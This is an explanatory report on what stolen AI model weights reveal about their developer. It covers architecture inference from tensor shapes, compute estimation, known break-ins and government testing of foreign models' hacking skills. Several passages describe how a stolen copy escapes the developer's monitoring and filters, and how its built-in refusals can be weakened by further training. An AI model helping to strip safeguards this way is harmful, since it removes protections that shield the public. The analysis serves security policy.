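# What stolen AI model weights reveal about the developer they were taken from

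## What a thief holds, and what the weights leave out

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training process rather than by hand. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access only to the output.

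Weights are files, and someone who gains access to a machine that stores them can copy them. The thief can then run the copy for tasks such as writing software or looking for security holes in a network, which is called operational use. The thief can also study the copy to learn how the developer builds its models, how good they are and what text they were trained on. This knowledge is the copy's intelligence value, and it depends first on what the stolen files contain.

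### What the numbers are

A language model's tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, estimates that three words make about four tokens. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table, and each row is a list of perhaps several thousand weights. The model sends that list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies it by further tables, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes the result on. The last table converts the final result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

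Each table is a tensor, a named array of weights with a fixed shape. For example, if a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each token has a row of 8,000 numbers, the tensor holds 800 million weights and takes up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A large model has hundreds of tensors or more. RAND cites an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, take up terabytes. The architecture is the plan for which tensor multiplies what, in what order, and which fixed operations happen in between.

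Developers make the weights in two stages. Pretraining starts from tensors full of random numbers. The developer feeds in a huge collection of text, and at every position the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next. The error at that position is −log p, which is close to zero when the model gave the right token a high probability and large when it gave it a tiny one. Call all the weights together θ, and the average error over a batch of text L(θ). The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

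θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) describes how the error changes when each weight is changed slightly, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Real training programs use more elaborate versions of this rule, called optimizers, and repeat it many times.

Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue almost any document and already has most of the finished product's knowledge, but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with a list of more questions. So the developer trains it further on example conversations and rewards it for answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. This stage, called post-training, includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

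Post-training normally changes the values in the same tensors and keeps their shapes, so there is no separate block of "safety weights" and nothing marks which numbers changed. The finished file holds only the final weights θ, without the learning rate η or the training text. Earlier values of θ are lost unless somebody saved them.

### Three kinds of haul

Not every theft would bring home the same files, and the difference matters a good deal for what a thief can find out.

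The least useful theft yields only the tensors, usually with their names and shapes. To run the model, the thief has to rebuild the architecture, which RAND thought "might be inferred from the structure of the weights". Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, was a little more cautious in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), saying that one can't always infer it fully. The thief also lacks the tokenizer. Row 41,207 of the embedding table holds the weights for token 41,207, but not the text that token stands for. Measuring the model's abilities, getting it to recite training text, and anything else that requires running it depend on how well the thief can fill these gaps.

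A runnable package adds to the weights the configuration file (settings such as the number of layers), the tokenizer and the serving code (software that loads the weights and answers requests). With it, the thief can test the model's abilities immediately. The tokenizer is also a clue to the training data, because developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text.

A thief can learn the most from a runnable package that comes with earlier versions of the same model, such as the base model or intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training). The thief can then compare the model before and after a stage of training, which is most useful for working out what the developer did in post-training, including safety training.

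Which of these a real thief would get is partly guesswork. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is far smaller, an engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it. An intruder able to reach the weights could therefore probably get the architecture too, so getting only the bare arrays may be the least likely outcome for a serious state operation. A machine that serves customers needs both the arrays and the code that runs them, so a copy taken there should be close to a runnable package. Base models and checkpoints aren't used to serve customers and are more likely to be in research storage. In 2024 RAND advised companies to gather all copies of their weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, and said that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented its urgent recommendations. How far they have done so since is not public.

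### What no copy of the weights contains

Even the richest haul leaves out much of what the developer has. Some of the gaps are obvious, others less so.

- The training data stays behind. RAND repeated a rumour of more than ten terabytes for GPT-4. The weights carry statistical traces of such a collection and, in places, passages that the model has memorized closely enough to repeat, but no list of documents or sources.
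- So does the training code, along with the know-how for keeping thousands of chips busy on a single run. Serving code is a different and much smaller thing.
- Optimizer settings, such as the learning rate and how it changed over the run, do not appear in a finished model. Checkpoints are a partial exception, because a developer who wants to resume an interrupted run also has to save the optimizer's running state.
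- Failed experiments leave no file behind in the winning model. A rival can see which design the developer settled on, but not what it beat, by how much, or whether anybody tested the alternatives at all.
- Staff knowledge is the hardest of these to pin down. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, deal with the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which they call algorithmic insights. In their account this knowledge is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They do add, in a footnote, that access to the weights can give away some of the innovations behind them.
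- Safeguards that run outside the model do not travel with it. Developers watch how customers use their systems, filter requests and close accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could find and ban accounts misusing its model Claude partly because it runs the model itself.

The absence of the developer's monitoring and filters helps a thief who wants to use the model. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, the developer's monitoring no longer matters once the model runs on somebody else's machines. But a thief who wants to know what the filters look for, or how often they miss, will learn nothing about either from the weights. The weights do contain the refusals that post-training built into the model.

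### The public record of theft

Little theft of model weights has happened in public view. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably. The first was Meta's Llama, in 2023, and the second was Miqu, from the French company Mistral, in 2024. Both developers had already shared the models outside the company, so neither leak resembled a burglary. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving Llama to more or less anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Mistral's chief executive said the company had given Miqu to clients quite freely, and that an overenthusiastic employee of one client had posted it online. He publicly suggested that the uploader might consider giving credit.

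The picture had not changed much by the autumn of 2026, when Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for an account of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper), the French version of a Reuters story, reports that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. It describes weights as the parameters and the code that make a model run, which is closer to the runnable package than to weights in the strict sense. Senators had asked similar questions in April, when nine AI companies received letters asking, among other things, whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to Senator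 Banks's office (2026). The companies did not immediately answer Reuters about Khanna's letters.

Break-ins that reached other material are much better documented than thefts of weights. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4; the company said the intruder saw only Slack channels open to all staff. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main code repository, which OpenAI says does not hold model weights. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data involved included business contacts and basic account records. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, describes all three incidents.

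Insider cases show the same pattern. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage conviction for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, and later sentenced him to just under a year in prison. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him over a hidden recorder, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge is unproven, and OpenAI says it has found no sign that he improperly accessed or transferred weights, according to *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer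 Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026), from the partisan outlet PJ Media.

The most prominent accusation of copying concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that distils a model sends it questions and collects the answers, without ever holding the weights. In September 2026, American law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, as Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

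The absence of a known case is decent evidence that amateurs and criminals have not stolen a frontier model, because they would probably have sold or published it, but it is much weaker evidence about states. Frontier models are large, and RAND assumed that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. But copying leaves the original in place, so the developer would not find the model missing. Nevo's example of a well-run state operation is the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers thought to work for Russian foreign intelligence had about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone noticed. He also says that private companies often play down what intruders took.

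### Why the evidence comes from published models

So no outside researcher has a stolen frontier model to examine and report on. Researchers do have open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A typical release is a runnable package, and researchers can easily reproduce the bare-arrays case by setting aside its configuration file and tokenizer. Many developers also publish the base model, and a few research groups add intermediate checkpoints, so all three hauls have a legal equivalent.

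Some of these models are strong. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, says the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some closed frontier models on particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News. If Moonshot's claim is roughly right, the gap between an open-weight stand-in and a closed frontier model is smaller than it was when Llama leaked.

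The rest of the evidence comes from small controlled experiments. Researchers train a model on text they have chosen, so they know the right answer, and then test whether a method recovers it from the weights. These experiments give the clearest evidence of whether an inference works, but their models are also the furthest in size from frontier models. A method that succeeds on a small model trained on one known collection can fail on a large one trained on much more varied text.

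Findings from open models carry over best to secret ones when they depend on the form of the files, since a secret model is also a set of tensors and the same arithmetic works on their shapes. Inferences that rely on recognising a familiar design carry over less well, since a secret model may use unpublished parts, and an open release often comes with a technical paper that tells the analyst what to look for. Findings about sensitive customer text carry over worst, because a company has more reason to keep confidential material out of its training data if it plans to publish the weights.

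Failure to recover something from an open-weight model is harder to interpret than success, because a state with more computing power and years to spend might manage what academics could not. Success shows that the information was in that model, but whether the same holds for a secret model depends on how similarly its developer trained it. Distillation complicates the comparison a little. If Chinese open-weight models did learn partly from the outputs of American ones, they may resemble the secret models more than their separate origins suggest. But some of what an analyst finds in them will then reflect the American developer's choices and some the Chinese developer's, with no easy way to tell which is which.

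## Architecture and scale: what the arrays show

The architecture is the easiest thing to learn from a stolen model, because the list of tensor names and shapes reveals much of it. Some parts have no tensor, though, and a thief without the code has to find them by trial. An analyst can also use the shapes to estimate the cost of running the model and, with one large guess, the cost of training it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty survey of motives for theft, claims that stolen weights give away the architecture "but not much else". That slightly overstates what the weights reveal about the architecture and slightly understates what else they reveal.

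### Counting the parameters of a real model

K2-Horizon 375B-A23B is a good test case because its developer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, published nearly everything about it, so inferences from its weights can be checked. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives the model's dimensions, which determine the array shapes below. A thief would start with the shapes and work out the dimensions.

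A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that carries each token through it. The token table has 250,624 rows of 6,144 numbers, so the vocabulary is 250,624 tokens and the width is 6,144, which is also one dimension of nearly every other tensor. Tensor names usually include a layer number. Ollama, a service for running open models on one's own machine, publishes tensor lists in which an older model's first layer has an array called blk.0.attn_q.weight, where "blk.0" means block (layer) 0. Counting the layer numbers in K2-Horizon would give 61.

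Each layer has four arrays for attention, the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens. Three of them turn a token's list into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes in more of the values whose keys match well. The fourth array converts the result back to the model's width. K2-Horizon's query array is 6,144 × 6,144, but its key and value arrays are only 6,144 × 1,024. An analyst can tell from that ratio that the model uses grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several query heads (parallel copies of the comparison) share one set of keys and values. The shapes don't determine the number of heads. The model has 48 query heads and 8 key heads of 128 numbers each, but 96 and 16 heads of 64 numbers would produce the same shapes.

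The rest of a layer is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Three of the 61 layers have one large network made of three arrays. In the other 58, a smaller version appears 193 times, next to an array of 6,144 × 192. These 58 layers each use a mixture of experts, in which only some sub-networks run for each token. The 6,144 × 192 array is the router, which scores 192 experts for each token, and the model runs the few with the highest scores. The 193rd expert runs for every token.

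| Part of the model | Arrays | Weights per copy | Copies | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6,144 × 6,144 twice; 6,144 × 1,024 twice | 88.1 million | 61 | 5.373 |
| Large feed-forward network | 6,144 × 16,384, three times | 302.0 million | 3 | 0.906 |
| Expert | 6,144 × 1,792, three times | 33.0 million | 11,194 | 369.739 |
| Router | 6,144 × 192 | 1.2 million | 58 | 0.068 |
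| Token table and output table | 250,624 × 6,144 | 1,540 million | 2 | 3.080 |

The last column adds up to 379.166 billion, and about 750,000 scaling weights between the layers bring the total to the 379.167 billion that *K2-Horizon* reports. As a cruder check, dividing the 758 GB file size by two bytes per weight gives 379 billion.

The experts hold about 97% of the total. The proportion is similar in Kimi K3, where 2.72 of 2.78 trillion parameters are in the experts, according to the Hugging Face community page *Kimi K3 GGUF*. The headline parameter count of such a model therefore mostly reflects the number and size of its experts, and is a poor guide to how much arithmetic the model does per token.

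That depends on the active parameters, the ones that take part in processing any one token. K2-Horizon runs 8 of its 192 routed experts plus the shared one. Those experts and all the non-expert parameters except the two vocabulary tables total 23.59 billion, again matching the published figure. But the 8 can't be read from the array shapes, because the router has 192 columns however many experts run. With 4 routed experts the active count would be 15.9 billion, and with 16 it would be 38.9 billion.

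Even the developer's own number of experts per token is only a setting. FriendliAI's *Why top-k = 4 is reasonable* describes a variant of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, that runs 4 experts per token instead of the original 6 with the weights unchanged. The company is promoting its own product, but the variant would be unlikely to exist if changing the setting broke the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two active parameter counts for one model, 8 billion and 16 billion.

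### Memory and serving cost

The memory a model needs follows almost directly from its number of weights. K2-Horizon's weights take 758 GB at two bytes each, about 379 GB at one byte, and about 190 GB at four bits, usually with some loss of quality. A real deployment needs more memory than the weights take up. vLLM's recipe *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* lists two H200 chips for a model whose weights take roughly 119 GB, although one chip holds 141 GB. At the same ratio, K2-Horizon at one byte per weight would need six or seven H200s, which in practice means one standard server with eight.

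Part of the spare memory holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the software keeps to avoid recomputing them. An analyst can calculate the size of this store from the array shapes too. K2-Horizon produces 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 250 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes 25 GB. It would take 150 GB if the keys and values were as wide as the queries, so an analyst who identifies the attention type also learns something about what the developer pays to serve long documents.

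Newer designs make this harder to read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much key-value cache as its predecessor V3.2, because it merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. The configuration file lists the merging ratios, which alternate between 128 and 4 across the layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

The thief can work out the memory the model needs to within a few per cent, but can estimate the developer's serving cost only much more loosely, because it depends on traffic and serving software, and neither is in the weights. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an eight-chip server rents for $25 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second for many users at once. A million tokens then cost about $1.40. If the same server has only a handful of users and produces 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost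 about $70.

### The compute estimate and the missing token count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, and analysts use it as a rough measure of how much a developer spent. The usual rule is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters and T the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To predict a token, the model uses each active weight for about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find ∇L(θ), the change in error for each weight, which takes about 4 more.

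A thief can read N almost exactly from the files. T isn't stored in any array, because each training step overwrites the same weights, and a model is the same size after one trillion tokens as after thirty trillion. From the weights alone, the thief can only estimate T by using the count reported for a comparable model, and reported counts vary a lot. The figures below come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* and *K2-Horizon*, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

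| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Estimated compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,220 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.5 |
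| LLM-jp-4 32B | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 2,740 | 0.24 |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 4,720 | 0.62 |

Bigger models don't get proportionally more text, so the analyst can't work out T from N. The ratio of tokens to active parameters varies tenfold, and the two LLM-jp-4 models got the same number of tokens although one has more than twice the active parameters. It is safer to use the range of token counts directly, 10.5 to 33 trillion. For K2-Horizon 375B that gives between 1.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which includes the 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculated from its real token count. If the analyst were also unsure whether 4, 8 or 16 experts run per token, the range would widen to between 1.0 and 7.7 × 10²⁴.

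A token count borrowed from a single other model can be badly wrong. If a thief had taken DeepSeek-V4-Pro before its release and assumed it was trained on as much text as Kimi K2, another huge Chinese mixture of experts, the thief would have estimated its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's reported 33 trillion tokens give 9.7 × 10²⁴, more than twice as much. Both comparisons test only the guess about tokens, not the factor of 6, because the figures based on reported token counts use that factor too.

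Token counts aren't directly comparable across models either, because tokenizers differ in how much text they fit into each token. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that its model was pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compared.

The rule also leaves out compute that a rival would want to know about. K2-Horizon's later pretraining stages, which its developers call mid-training, add 1.9 trillion tokens and raise the estimate to 2.4 × 10²⁴. Supervised training on example conversations adds about 2% more. The developers also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for their training collections, but the compute used to generate it can't be seen in the finished model, and neither can the compute used in failed runs. Estimates from weights are therefore closer to a lower bound on the developer's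 compute than to the total.

Knowing something about the developer's hardware would help more than studying the arrays further. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, whose compute budget was based on 512 B200 chips running for about 70 days, or 3.1 billion chip-seconds. If each chip sustained 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a guess based on roughly a third of its rated speed, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 12.5 trillion tokens. A state that has stolen the weights and also knows roughly how many chips the developer used and for how long, from satellite pictures or purchase records, can run the same calculation and narrow its guess at T.

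### Rebuilding a model without names or code

The analysis so far assumed a tidy file. The GreaterWrong forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* considers a harder case, an unreleased model with no public information and no code. Its participants agree that the sizes, and probably the names, of the tensors would reveal a good deal. One thinks that trying each candidate and running benchmarks would quickly identify a standard activation function (the simple curve that a layer applies to its intermediate numbers). Another estimates that the whole job would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer built in. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but the dependence on novelty is believable.

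K2-Horizon has about 34,000 arrays if each expert's arrays are separate. Without the array names, a thief could still use the shapes to sort the arrays into kinds and count the layers from the repeats. But within a layer, the query array and the final attention array are both 6,144 × 6,144, and the key and value arrays also match each other in shape. If someone has shuffled the file, the shapes don't show which expert belongs to which column of the router. The order of arrays in the file would normally settle most of this, so a thief is unlikely to face the full problem. Some formats also merge arrays. Ollama's listing for a 2026 mixture-of-experts model has a single 2,048 × 8,192 attention array for queries, keys and values, and the shape alone doesn't show where one ends and the next begins.

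A thief can at least score each attempted reconstruction by how well it predicts text. A model that has learned nothing gives each of K2-Horizon's 250,624 tokens the same probability, so its average loss per token is ln 250,624, or about 12.4. A good base model should score somewhere near 2 on ordinary prose, so a badly wrong reconstruction is obvious. The test requires a tokenizer, and a thief would naturally start with the ones OpenAI has published for some of its closed models.

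Mistakes about the shapes of arrays usually cause obvious errors. Kimi K3 failed to load in the standard software when Moonshot released it, because the code expected 96 numbers in one array of each of 69 layers and the file held 128. Both sizes were plausible, as the discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model shows. The model has 96 heads of 128 numbers, and because 96 × 128 equals 128 × 96, several neighbouring tensors fitted either size. A user who tried the fix that widened the code to 128 got an error on the first run. The same user then found that the last 32 stored values were exactly zero in all 69 layers, evidently padding. Another user pointed to a tensor of 96 × 7,168 that fits only 96 heads. Outsiders settled this without theft or inside knowledge, though they did have the rest of the code.

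Design choices that have no array of their own are harder to recover from the weights. The three arrays in each of K2-Horizon's feed-forward networks suggest a gated design, in which one array's output scales another's, but they don't show which activation function it uses. A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's configuration that a user posted on Hugging Face lists that model's activation function, SiLU, and the number of experts per token, six. The settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config* also include the formula that turns router scores into expert weightings and a limit on how large some intermediate values may grow. *DeepSeek-V4* gives that limit as 10. Someone who left it out might notice no difference on most text, since the developers added it to catch rare outliers.

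Position encoding is another setting of this kind. Many models, including K2-Horizon, encode the order of tokens by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. In the usual scheme, pair i at position p turns by an angle of p × b^(−2i/d), where d is the number of rotating values per head and b is a constant that the developer picks. The rotation uses no weights. K2-Horizon started with b = 500,000, and its developers raised it when they extended the model to longer texts. They also rotate only 64 of the 128 numbers in each head, so an analyst who assumed the common choice of rotating all of them would be wrong. A slightly wrong b should do little harm between neighbouring words but more over long distances, so the rebuilt model might pass a test on single paragraphs and fail on a long report.

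New designs are harder to work out, because the analyst may not know what to try. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, four parallel copies of each token's list of numbers pass between the layers, and small learned arrays mix them. One dimension of these arrays is 28,672, four times the model's width, so a careful reader could infer the four copies. The arrays would not show that the code turns the mixing numbers into a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one, by rescaling rows and columns in turn 20 times. DeepSeek published this method, but an analyst of a secret model would have to reinvent it or find the code.

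SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* describes one person's effort to rebuild Google's Gemma 3n from a compiled file. That person thought the part that handles images was probably based on MobileNetV4, a known Google design. When Google released the code, Hugging Face described that part as MobileNet-V5, a new version. The outsider had recognised the family but missed the change, and the rebuilt code did not yet run. One hobbyist's results are weak evidence of what a state laboratory could do.

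The harder case may rarely arise, since RAND and several participants in the GreaterWrong thread think a thief who could take the weights would probably also take some of the code. But *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of models on Hugging Face, notes that even an ordinary download is often unusable if its configuration file is missing or inconsistent, however good its weights.

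### Traces of the training run

A few training choices leave an array in the weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* lists an extra layer for predicting more than one token ahead, which shows that the developer trained the model to do that. It also lists a bias for each expert, which the developer adjusts during training to spread tokens evenly across experts. These arrays are clues to the training method, but not to settings such as the learning rate.

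An analyst might try to recover those from the values of the weights, which hold more information than one might expect, at least in tiny networks. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained predictors on four collections of small image classifiers, 120,000 networks in all. Using simple statistics of a network's weights and no test images, they predicted its accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But the predictors learned from thousands of networks of the same design whose accuracy was already known. No thief has thousands of variants of a frontier model, and accuracy is easier to measure by running the model.

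Work on language models is newer and smaller in scale. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a network that reads another model's weights as a graph, to estimate the mixture of training text and detect later fine-tuning. Compared with earlier methods of the same type, it cuts the error in estimating the mixture by 25% and halves the error in locating changed weights. The paper describes these tasks as small-scale proxies, and they do not include recovering the optimizer or learning rate. Another experiment, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), asks an AI model to read the weights of a character-level language model, roughly 7 million in all, and name the language it was trained on without running it. The instructions supply the activation function, the scaling and the order of operations, which a thief with only the arrays would lack.

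*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that a correct guess about training data may come from what the reader already knew about popular datasets rather than from the weights. The same is true of training settings. An analyst who says that a stolen DeepSeek model used the Muon optimizer would be right about V4, but could have inferred that from DeepSeek's earlier publications and trends in the field.

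*DeepSeek-V4* gives the training recipe for V4-Pro, which an analyst with only the weights would be missing. The Muon optimizer updated most of the weights, and AdamW updated the token table, the output table and the scaling weights. The learning rate rose to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to a tenth of that at the end, while batches grew to 94.4 million tokens and training passages lengthened in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million. When the error suddenly jumped, the team rolled the run back a little and for a while chose experts using an older copy of the weights, which added about 20% to the time per step. This fix might be the most useful part of the recipe for somebody training a trillion-parameter model, though DeepSeek's engineers say they don't fully understand why it works.

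Guessing at the reasons behind a design can mislead too. K2-Horizon's developers took the 32-billion-parameter model's depth of 64 layers, width of 5,120 and attention heads from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, as an established starting point. Someone studying K2-Horizon might wrongly conclude that careful experiments had led to those numbers.

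## Measuring what the rival's model can do

A thief who has a runnable package, or has rebuilt one, can run the model and test how good it is. A rival government may care more about this than about the details of the architecture, because a model that can break into networks matters to it whatever the design. But most people measure models by paying for an account and scoring the answers, so the thief gains only what a private copy adds to those tests.

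### What a private copy adds

Testing a model through a public service leaves a record with the company that runs it. The company can see which questions the tester cares about, and sending it secret test questions makes them less secret. It can also change the service from one week to the next. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it controlled. It cautioned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

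Tests of Kimi K3 give some idea of what testers miss without the weights. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Until the weights were released, outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Between those dates, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models they compared.

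The filters that companies run outside their public models block some of the requests that a hostile government would most like to test. AISI and CAISI tested American models with these outer filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. OpenAI is very unlikely to make that arrangement with a foreign intelligence service, but a stolen copy lacks the outer filters, so the thief starts from roughly the same position as the British and American testers.

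The thief can go further than CAISI, which left the models' built-in refusals in place. The thief can keep training the copy, either to weaken those refusals or to strengthen a skill the developer neglected. Some companies let customers do a little of this training, but the companies can monitor it and turn it off.

### Governments testing other countries' models

The closest legal equivalent to testing a stolen model is a government running another country's open-weight model on its own machines. CAISI did this in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models, comparing them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On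 a set of school math competition problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%.

Neither evaluation put the gap in months. CAISI estimated the gap in months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* followed in July with a comparison limited to hacking. The table's figure in months for CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 comes from the release dates of the models it matched.

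| Evaluator | Model | Baseline it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, across five domains | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 overall; Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks; Opus 4.5 on long ones | 4 months; just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks | 5 months |

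To get from scores to months, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has a skill level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these numbers to the results of 35 models and puts skill on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI then asks when American models reached V4 Pro's current level.

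How capable a model appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI rated it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, including tasks that developers could not easily have trained on. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, but they were almost level, at 90% and 91%, on GPQA, a published set of graduate-level science questions. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A government holding a stolen model could check the developer's claims in the same way, using questions the developer has never seen.

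AISI's short tasks were 70 problems in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography, with five attempts at each. They ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to work that normally takes more than ten years' experience. AISI tested longer work on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was already behind the frontier when it came out seven months earlier, so V4 Pro's lag on that network must be longer than the "4 to 7 months" in AISI's summary. However, AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

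Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall on the benchmark and the top American models scored 76.2%.

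Estimates from the autumn of 2026 are even further apart. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 stands. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese models 3% behind on LiveBench, a general benchmark. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) gave an estimated gap of up to nine months.

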